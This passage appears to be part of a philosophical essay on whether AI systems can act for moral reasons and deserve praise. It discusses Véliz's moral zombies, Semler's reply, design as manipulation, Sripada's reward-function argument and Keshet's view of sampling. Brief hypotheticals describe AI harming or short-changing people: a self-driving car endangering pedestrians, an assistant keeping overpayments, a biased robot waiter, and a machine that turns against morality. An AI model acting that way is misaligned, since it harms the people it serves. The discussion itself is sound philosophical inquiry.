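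The first step also has odd results. Purves and colleagues accept that a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians faces a serious objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They add that other considerations can outweigh the objection, and here they probably would. Philosophical Disquisitions gives a similar example, in which a soldier with sound moral judgment hits the wrong target 20% of the time and a weapon with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is preferable to soldiers who will only probably act for the right ones.

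These replies concern whether to use the weapons. They leave open whether a machine could ever earn moral credit, and the example of the sociopathic soldier helps little with that question. He is conscious and acts for reasons, such as his love of orders, but not for moral reasons. His case shows that having feelings isn't enough to make an agent respond to moral reasons, but it doesn't show that feelings are necessary.

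### What changes when machines learn

The argument about rules assumes that people must write down the principles a machine follows. Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from a large number of cases. A language model's arithmetic follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of these rules is a moral principle. The cells in a human brain presumably obey the laws of physics just as strictly, yet McDowell did not conclude that people lack moral judgment.

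Learning does not guarantee good judgment. A refund assistant might learn from thousands of cases that customers who complain loudly should get their money back. But that would be a fault in what it learned, which is a different problem from the one McDowell described.

The argument about reasons is harder to dismiss, because a machine that learns might still have no beliefs or desires. But it is less obvious now than it was in 2015 that machines do not act for reasons. Purves and colleagues were thinking of narrow systems that could not play chess, diagnose an illness or pass for human in conversation, and it is easy to deny that such a system takes anything as a reason. A language model can state whose money the $20 is, explain why that matters and act differently when the fact changes. Anyone who denies that it acts for reasons has to explain what it lacks.

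Semler reports that Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argued in 2017 that robots cannot make moral decisions or act for reasons because they are not conscious. Semler objects that they do not explain why consciousness is necessary. If the problem is that morality cannot be codified, it comes from how engineers program machines, not from the machines' lack of consciousness.

### Véliz on moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no phenomenal consciousness. It screams when it touches a hot stove but feels no pain. In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that zombies would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are moral zombies because they cannot feel.

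According to Véliz, as quoted by Semler, responding to moral reasons involves feeling their pull. When we consider doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this motivates us. We need not have felt every kind of pain, but we must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. An algorithm has no such sense, so it cannot care about anyone. On this view, the refund assistant could work out that the customer is $20 short and pay her, but it would not care that she was short.

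In Véliz's argument, feeling motivates people to act and is how they learn what is at stake for others. A machine might have some other source of motivation and still not know what pain is, so a reply to Véliz has to address both roles.

### Semler's reply

Semler defines a moral agent as, roughly, an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Such an agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness.

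On the standard theory of action, an agent acts intentionally when its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. Semler argues that these states often involve no feeling. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to take her passport to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she also wants to share her knowledge, but neither desire has to feel like anything.

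However, Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious. Even if having beliefs and desires doesn't require any particular feeling, it doesn't follow that a being with no feelings at all could have them. To argue that it could, Semler relies on theories that define beliefs and desires by what they do. On those theories, anything with states that function the same way has beliefs and desires, whether or not it has ever felt anything.

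Raffaele Rodogno raises a similar problem about concepts, arguing that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without experiencing moral emotions. He compares an unfeeling agent to a blind woman whose device tells her the frequency of the light from everything she touches. She could reason about colours in most ways, but would not grasp their connection with moods such as calm. Semler replies that she could learn that blue makes people calm, and even the brain mechanism behind it. It would be too strict to say that she has no concept of colour. Similarly, an agent can have the concept of a promise without ever having felt let down by a broken one.

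Responding to moral reasons involves noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons and adjusting one's decisions to them. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a slower one. He must notice that someone would get hurt, count this against the quick path and be able to choose the other one. Feelings often help people do this, but Semler thinks they are not necessary. If we learned that no feelings had influenced a woman's long series of sensible moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

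Feelings can also interfere with moral action. *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (Lim 2019) cites a 2007 case in which a helicopter gunner in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett suggests that fear or stress may have affected what he saw. Lim adds that soldiers in battle rarely have time to feel the gravity of each decision to shoot. If acting for moral reasons required such a feeling at that moment, many human soldiers would not meet the requirement either. Véliz can reply that the soldiers have at least felt pain and grief at other times.

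Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. An assistant that understood why the shop must return the $20 could explain the reason and work out that the shop must also return an unused deposit. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

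Elisa Aaltola thinks that moral agency requires sharing other people's feelings, not just understanding them. Aaltola's evidence is that psychopaths are good at representing what other people feel but do not share the feelings. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that poor rational self-control, rather than a lack of shared feeling, may prevent them from being moral agents.

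Semler also argues that people understand harms far outside their own experience. Mel does not know what depression is like just from having been sad. Nobody can imagine how an octopus suffers, yet people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. These examples weaken the idea that we understand other people's pain by extrapolating from our own. But they all involve people who have felt something, so they do not refute Véliz's claim that moral understanding requires at least some experience of pleasure or pain.

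On motivation, Semler points out that most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure. Someone can help a stranger for the stranger's sake, regardless of how it makes her feel. This is true, but it answers only part of Véliz's argument, because distress may be what makes a woman jump into a pond to save a child, even if she isn't trying to relieve that distress. Semler's better reply is that an unfeeling agent could desire that other people be well off, and that this desire could move it to act.

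Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. The argument mainly shifts the burden of proof to defenders of the consciousness requirement, who must say which necessary ability an unfeeling agent would lack, and why. Semler also accepts that it will not persuade people who think moral responsibility depends on emotions.

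Thought experiments about zombies are unlikely to settle the dispute. Semler imagines a zombie that harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation, and sees no good reason not to hold it responsible. Véliz concludes that the same kind of being is not a moral agent. Philosophers also disagree about whether zombies are possible. They are impossible if anything that functions exactly like a human must also feel. In that case, a machine that functioned this way would be conscious, and the consciousness requirement would not exclude it.

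Semler's argument is about what machines could be in principle. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler argues that existing AI systems are not moral agents because they lack mental states, moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons, not because they lack consciousness.

### What the right-reasons authors are committed to

Semler lists Arpaly among the philosophers who deny that moral agency requires consciousness, but notes that such views usually concern particular acts. Huck can protect Jim because Jim is a person, even if Huck isn't aware that this is his reason. But Huck is conscious and feels a great deal, including guilt about Miss Watson. His case shows that an agent need not be conscious of his reason, but it leaves open whether he must be conscious at all. Arpaly's theory explains what makes particular acts praiseworthy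 and does not try to identify which beings can deserve praise.

Arpaly's treatment of emotion also leaves the question open. She treats emotion only as a sign of moral concern, so an unfeeling agent could have such concern if it consists in something else. But her examples are all of people, in whom emotion usually accompanies the other signs. Someone could accept everything she writes about people and still think that a being that never felt anything would lack moral concern, even if it showed the other signs.

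Markovits's thesis is just as neutral, since it does not require the agent to feel anything about its reasons. Purves and colleagues could therefore use it against machines only by adding their own claim that machines have no reasons.

Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory defines desire by its role in learning, so a creature that could not feel anything could still have desires. If the theory is right, and caring about people means wanting them to be well, then Véliz is wrong that caring requires feeling. But the theory probably also implies that a language model with fixed weights has no intrinsic desires, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to argue that machines can act for moral reasons.

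The theory also does not answer Véliz's point about understanding. Good will requires the right concepts, so if relieving pain is part of the good, an agent that wants to relieve it must be able to think of it as pain.

### Caring about pain without having felt it

Semler's own example of an unfeeling moral agent avoids this difficulty. The agent helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. But this motive is concern for rightness as such, which gives an act no moral worth on the right-reasons account. For its act to have moral worth, the agent would have to help because the stranger is in pain, and want the pain to stop.

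Suppose a hospital's monitoring model detects that a patient's dose of painkiller is too low and alerts a nurse. The alert is right because the patient is in pain. The model has learned that injuries cause pain, that drugs reduce it and that people will do almost anything to escape it. A critic could say that these facts cover only the causes of pain, its treatment and how people react to it, and that what matters is that pain hurts. If the model's only goal were to stop the groaning and lower the patient's heart rate, it would be like the man who refuses to torture a prisoner because he dislikes seeing current pass through skin.

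One could test for this by giving the model a choice between a drug that relieves the patient's pain and one that paralyses her and steadies her pulse but leaves her suffering. A model that responded only to the outward signs would treat the two drugs as equivalent. If it chose the first drug because the patient would still be suffering under the second, it would be responding to the pain itself, at least in the functional sense.

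Véliz could answer that the model would still not know what it was trying to prevent. This is partly true, but people can care about experiences they have never had. Someone born unable to feel physical pain could presumably still carry a child out of a burning house because burns would hurt the child. Semler quotes Lidal Dror's remark about the pain of oppression, that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, "rather than what exactly the hurt feels like".

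A person who cannot feel physical pain has still been lonely or disappointed, and so knows what it is for something to feel bad. The hospital's model may never have felt anything. Whether it can think about suffering then depends on what makes a thought about suffering. The model needs no feelings of its own if its thought can be about pain because pain caused people to write the words it learned from, or because of the role the thought plays in its reasoning. But if thinking about a feeling requires having had some feeling, a model that has never had one cannot want the patient's pain to stop, whatever it does about the drugs.

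The right-reasons account requires less of the model than some other theories would, because the agent does not have to understand why pain matters. Huck, for example, could not have explained why it matters that Jim is a person. The model would need to represent the patient's pain and be moved by it for its own sake, but it would not need to fully appreciate how bad pain is. The account therefore gives little support to the claim that acting for moral reasons always requires consciousness, though it does not rule that out.

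Some right acts also have little to do with anyone's feelings. The refund assistant has to grasp that the $20 belongs to the customer, and people don't learn about ownership, equality or democracy by feeling them. If keeping other people's money is wrong in itself, an assistant that had never felt anything might still be able to return the $20 for the right reason. Classical utilitarians think the repayment matters only because of the happiness it produces. If they are right, the assistant would have to care about the customer's happiness, and an assistant with no feelings would face the same difficulty with happiness as the hospital's model does with pain.

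## Whether a model can earn praise for motives its makers gave it

Suppose the refund assistant returns the $20 because the money belongs to the customer, and it cares about her claim for its own sake. Its developers chose what to train it on, and with different training it might have kept the money. A critic could say that the developers deserve any credit for its honesty. Whether the critic is right depends partly on what kind of responsibility moral worth requires.

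### What an act reveals about an agent

Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability, which Levy summarises in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it when it is fair to impose sanctions on her or give her benefits because of it. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) adds answerability, which concerns whether it makes sense to ask her to justify what she did.

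Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title and discusses his example of a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask for her reasons, yet her caring still reveals something about her. Smith thinks she does have reasons. A mother who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again would probably not feel this way, so the caring seems to respond to their shared history. Smith concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

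Moral worth requires attributability. Arpaly defines moral worth as the extent to which an act "speaks well of the agent". *Worthy of Praise* also argues that attributability explains praiseworthiness better than accountability does. If Smith is right, moral worth requires answerability too, but Smith's version of answerability may not exclude Huck. In Smith's view, people can treat something as a reason without being aware that they do. For example, someone with egalitarian opinions can unknowingly treat a person's race as a reason not to hire her. Huck could treat Jim's personhood as a reason in the same way.

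An act can reflect well on an agent even if nobody can reward or punish that agent. If a man drowns while pushing a stranger to safety, he can no longer benefit from a reward, but the rescue still shows what he cared about. The refund assistant has no salary and perhaps no welfare, so it may never be fair or unfair to reward it, but its refund could still show concern for the customer.

In a more demanding sense, an agent deserves praise just because she performed an act and understood its moral status, not because praising her would do some good. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems cannot have this "basic desert" responsibility. Arpaly also writes about what agents deserve, but the credit she gives Huck for protecting Jim cannot depend on such understanding, because he misunderstands the act's moral status.

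Even so, a $20 refund may not earn anyone much praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that minor wrongs may deserve blame, while minimally decent behaviour doesn't seem enough for praise.

### Design as covert manipulation

According to the objection from design, the assistant's concern is not its own. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares a machine's design to covert manipulation. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks every option Y has that would spare Z. Y can still be responsible for emptying Z's bank account, because Y may have wanted to do it anyway. But if X plants the beliefs and desires that lead Y to harm Z, Courtenage thinks Y is not responsible. Y does what Y wants, but only because X chose what Y wants. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control.

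Courtenage argues that machines are in the same position as the manipulated Y. Makers need some assurance that a machine will pursue their goal, so they determine what it seeks and how it chooses. Adding randomness doesn't free the machine, because its makers put the randomness there. Letting it rewrite its own code doesn't help either, since it would judge each change by the standards they gave it. Courtenage thinks a company can be responsible, even though it also has founders and a purpose, because its decisions depend on human members whose wills the founders did not design.

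Courtenage allows that a machine might still be responsible if its design is weak enough. For example, a robot's makers could give it only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and let it learn from happy people how to do this. Language models may fall between this robot and a machine with a narrow purpose. Developers choose the training methods and describe the character they want, but the models also learn from what many other people have written, and sometimes acquire tendencies nobody intended.

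Yet if a model deserves more credit the less its developers controlled its motives, models will deserve less credit as developers get better at giving them good motives. A model that came to care about customers through an error in training would have a better claim to credit than one whose developers had meant it to care. We don't judge people this way. A generous woman deserves no less credit for a gift because her parents set out to raise a generous daughter. Courtenage could reply that parents never have as much control as developers, but it is hard to see why that should matter if the resulting concern is the same.

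### Sripada's argument from the reward function

Sripada's argument in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* doesn't rely on manipulation. In a reinforcement learning agent, the reward function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. Suppose the function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent might choose grapes by accident, or because it is mistaken about where the cheese is. But if it knows where its actions lead and makes no errors, it will choose cheese. It can't learn to value grapes more, because the reward function sets the standard by which it learns.

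The same would be true of an agent whose reward function favoured harm over help. It could not knowingly and competently choose to help, and no amount of learning would change its aims. Sripada concludes that it would not be truly responsible for the harm it did.

Sripada considers several ways to avoid this conclusion:

- **Randomness:** this makes the agent less predictable but doesn't give it better aims.
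- **A reward function that can change:** the agent would need a higher-order reward function to choose between the alternatives, and that function would be fixed.
- **A formal aim:** makers could tell the agent to do whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is. But they could equally have told it to do whatever its selfish interests require.
- **A comparison with belief:** people who start with poor guesses can still reach the truth if they get enough evidence, so perhaps an agent could learn its way to good aims. Sripada replies that the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which people revise their guesses, and evidence does not revise that standard.

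The argument does not assume determinism. It would also apply to people if they are reinforcement learning agents, which Sripada considers an open empirical question. People acquire new interests, but on this view those interests build on likings they did not choose. For instance, a boy who enjoys his father's company and displays of athleticism may become devoted to the Detroit Lions.

Sripada's argument is less persuasive about praise than about blame. An agent with a good reward function could not knowingly and competently choose harm, but that inability is not an obvious reason to deny it credit. A woman who cares too much about her friend to betray him deserves no less credit for her loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers such as Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have questioned whether praise and blame require the same capacities.

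The encyclopedia also describes Harry Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black. Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it if necessary, but Jones does it without interference. Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. For Frankfurt, the important question is whether a person "acts for reasons of his own".

A defender of Sripada could say that reasons from a fixed reward function are not the agent's own. But a language model's reward function is part of its training program, and the finished model need not aim at what that program rewarded. A model that earned high scores by pleasing people might still knowingly accept a bad rating to do right by someone. Even so, its aims would have come from a process it did not choose.

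### Judging the motive and not its history

On the right-reasons account, an agent can deserve credit for acting on a motive it did not choose. Arpaly discusses Huck alongside Oskar Schindler, the German businessman who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis, and a student who preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping other students. She argues that they deserve praise because they respond to moral reasons, and obviously not for training themselves or building their own characters. Arpaly adds that the account does not rely on the concept of freedom, so it could support a theory on which responsibility is compatible with determinism.

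A good motive can also be new. In Arpaly's example, a novel makes a teacher devoted to his students. Deep concerns seldom change overnight, so we would normally wait to see whether his devotion lasts. But waiting is an imperfect test of how deep it is. If we already knew it was deep, we could give him full credit at once and say that his character had changed. A long history can also mislead us, since a fair-weather friend of many years may willingly inform on you when the Nazis come to power.

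The teacher's conversion alone does not answer the design objection, because the novel may have given him reasons to care, perhaps by showing him what his students' lives were like. Suppose instead that a neuroscientist secretly operates on him and gives him the same devotion. The next day he stays late with a struggling student because she needs help. His motive is the same as if he had read the novel, so he earns the same credit under Arpaly's formula.

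Many people will find this hard to accept, and the account can partly explain why. If the neuroscientist had planted only an intention to stay late that day, the student's need would not have moved the teacher, and he would earn no credit. Courtenage's manipulated Y resembles this version, because Y cannot conceive of doing anything but harming Z. In the original version, however, the teacher notices when students are in trouble, gives up his evenings for them, and would go home if they were fine, so a right-reasons theorist has to give him credit.

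That verdict is easier to accept if we separate the operation from the help he gave the student. He deserves no credit for becoming devoted, since he did nothing to bring that about, but he did help her because she needed it. We judge bad motives the same way. People who take the pill from Chappell's demon acquire their cruelty artificially, but their cruelty is still contemptible.

The operation also wrongs the teacher by replacing what he cared about without his consent, which may be why his new devotion seems foreign to him. A model trained for the first time may have had no settled concerns to replace, so the comparison with manipulation is weaker here. It fits better when a company retrains a model that already had such concerns.

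Even if a further training run could turn the refund assistant into a miser within an hour, its present concern need not be shallow. A manager's complaint about profits tests the depth of that concern by giving the assistant a reason to act against it, whereas retraining removes the concern. A brain injury could similarly remove a mother's love for her children, but nobody would conclude that she had never loved them much. Retraining would also not change whatever moral worth the assistant's earlier refunds had.

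Easy retraining makes it harder to assess how deep the assistant's concern is. When a person's concern disappears overnight, we suspect it was never deep, because deep human concerns seldom disappear so quickly. But if retraining can remove even a model's deepest concerns within an hour, losing a concern this way is not evidence that it was shallow.

### Whether a model must own its acts

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not own what they produce, wherever their motives came from. The argument has four premises:

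1. Moral responsibility requires the kind of agency that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and a capacity for self-attributed action.
3. This agency is the form of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.

Keshet concludes that models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. A state has intrinsic intentionality when it is about something for the system itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Self-attributed action involves taking an act as one's own, as people do when they make a promise and can later admit they broke it.

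In support of the fourth premise, Keshet points out that software usually picks a model's next word by sampling from its probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, but this randomness is not choice. A model may generate a claim that people ought to keep promises in one context and a defense of breaking them in another. Keshet thinks the model cannot reconcile these outputs or treat either as binding. The same applies to models that write out their reasoning, because they still select answers by criteria such as likelihood or an external score.

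A right-reasons theorist can agree that randomness is not choice. The dispute does not depend on randomness, because developers can remove it by always taking the most probable word. The theorist should also accept that some form of intentionality is necessary, since an agent that returns money because it belongs to the customer must represent whose money it is.

The second premise should be rejected if it is meant to cover moral worth. Huck lies to the slave hunters to protect Jim because Jim is a person, and that motive earns him credit. Keshet could say that Huck owns the lie, since he blames himself for it afterwards, but his motive would have been the same if he had forgotten the lie by evening and never thought of it as his own act. Self-attribution may matter more for accountability, since it seems unfair to demand amends from something that cannot recognise an act as its own.

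The theorist can also question the fourth premise. Keshet holds that models do not respond to reasons because statistical correlations govern what they do, but a system can work by statistics and still respond to reasons. In the invented refund test, the assistant paid much less often when the $20 was the shop's, so its probabilities depended on a morally relevant fact. A researcher could also test Keshet's claim about promises by showing a model both of its answers and seeing whether it revises one and then keeps to the revision.

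### Whether a praiseworthy machine must be able to reject morality

Podschwadek (2017) argues in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* that a praiseworthy machine would have to endorse the moral rules it follows. In the paper's thought experiment, a maintenance robot called MU14 needs to get through a doorway, but its colleague Frank is in the way and refuses to move. MU14 believes that shocking him with its taser would clear the doorway, but also that doing so would be morally impermissible. On Podschwadek's view, MU14 deserves praise for leaving Frank alone only if it also believes that it is good to accept this moral belief as a valid guide.

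MU14 must also be able to stop endorsing morality. If its makers had hard-wired the rules, it would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is a good knife. Podschwadek concludes that a praiseworthy machine must be able to turn against morality. It might notice that moral rules are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and stop treating them as reasons.

None of these beliefs is about the shock hurting Frank. On the right-reasons account, that harm should be what stops MU14. If it is, MU14 can earn praise without any belief about whether moral rules are valid, and without being able to stop caring about Frank. A knife earns no praise because it has no motives, and it would still earn none if it could make itself blunt. If this is right, a machine could deserve praise even if its makers gave it a concern for people that it can't abandon. But the concern would have to be real, and building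 that may be harder than wiring in a rule.

### Who gets the credit

Giving a model credit need not take any from its makers. Suppose Kant's shopkeeper hires an honest clerk because honesty is good for trade. The clerk charges a child the right price because it would be unfair to cheat her, and the shopkeeper's reason for hiring him does not spoil this motive. The clerk's parents may also deserve credit for raising him well. They and the clerk deserve credit for different things, as a developer and a model could:

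| | The assistant repays because the money is the customer's | The assistant repays to get a good rating |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained it out of concern for customers | Credit for both | Credit for the developer's effort only |
| The developer trained it only to increase sales | Credit for the assistant only | No credit for either |

When neither deserves credit, the customer gets her money back, but there may be nobody to praise. This could be called a merit gap, by analogy with a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible. Gogoshin argues that responsibility gaps are not unique to AI and do not threaten what we should care about. Merit gaps are not new either, since Kant's shopkeeper charged all his customers a fair price and earned no moral credit for it. They also seem less troubling, because a customer who has her $20 back has nothing to complain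 about, while someone injured by a machine may reasonably want a person to answer for it.

Merit gaps could still be harmful. Gogoshin describes theories on which praise and blame help people become more sensitive to moral reasons. If software handles every refund, a young clerk will have fewer chances to return money honestly and learn from other people's approval.

Makers can also remain accountable for what a model does, whoever gets the credit. Keshet argues that responsibility stays with the designers, companies, institutions and users. This is plausible for compensation. If a shop's assistant keeps customers' overpayments, the shop owes those customers their money, even if the assistant's conduct also shows indifference to them.

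### Praising a machine that may not deserve it

It might make sense to praise a model even if it deserves no credit. Altehenger and Menges (2024) make a similar argument about blame in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, asking what blaming people achieves and whether blaming AI systems could achieve it too. In their example, a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians can blame the car to protest, make their position clear, and start a conversation about how cars ought to behave. People blame dead slaveholders, who cannot reply, for similar purposes. Users who stop relying on an AI system also change their relationship with it, as they might with a charity that misused their donations.

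Retribution is an exception, because blame probably can't harm these systems, but Altehenger and Menges doubt that retribution is valuable anyway. They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They have also argued, with Schulte, that AI systems can be blameworthy, but their conclusion here doesn't depend on that claim. Blaming an innocent person is unfair partly because blame harms her, and this concern doesn't apply to a system that blame can't harm.

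Blaming a machine could let its makers off too easily. Altehenger and Menges take this worry seriously, but reply that there may be nobody else to blame, or a victim may need support immediately. If a robot waiter served white customers first, for example, other diners might want to object on the spot.

Altehenger and Menges do not discuss praise, but much of their argument applies to it too. A father who praises the refund assistant in front of his son can teach him that shops should admit their mistakes. A manager who trusts the assistant with larger sums after a year of honest refunds changes their working relationship. Protest has no obvious counterpart in praise. Undeserved praise has its own risks, because customers who admire the assistant's honesty may stop checking their bills, and the company that sells it has little reason to correct them.

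Altehenger and Menges suggest that future systems could learn from blame. If the assistant could learn from praise too, praising it could strengthen its concern for customers, but could also replace that concern with a desire for praise.
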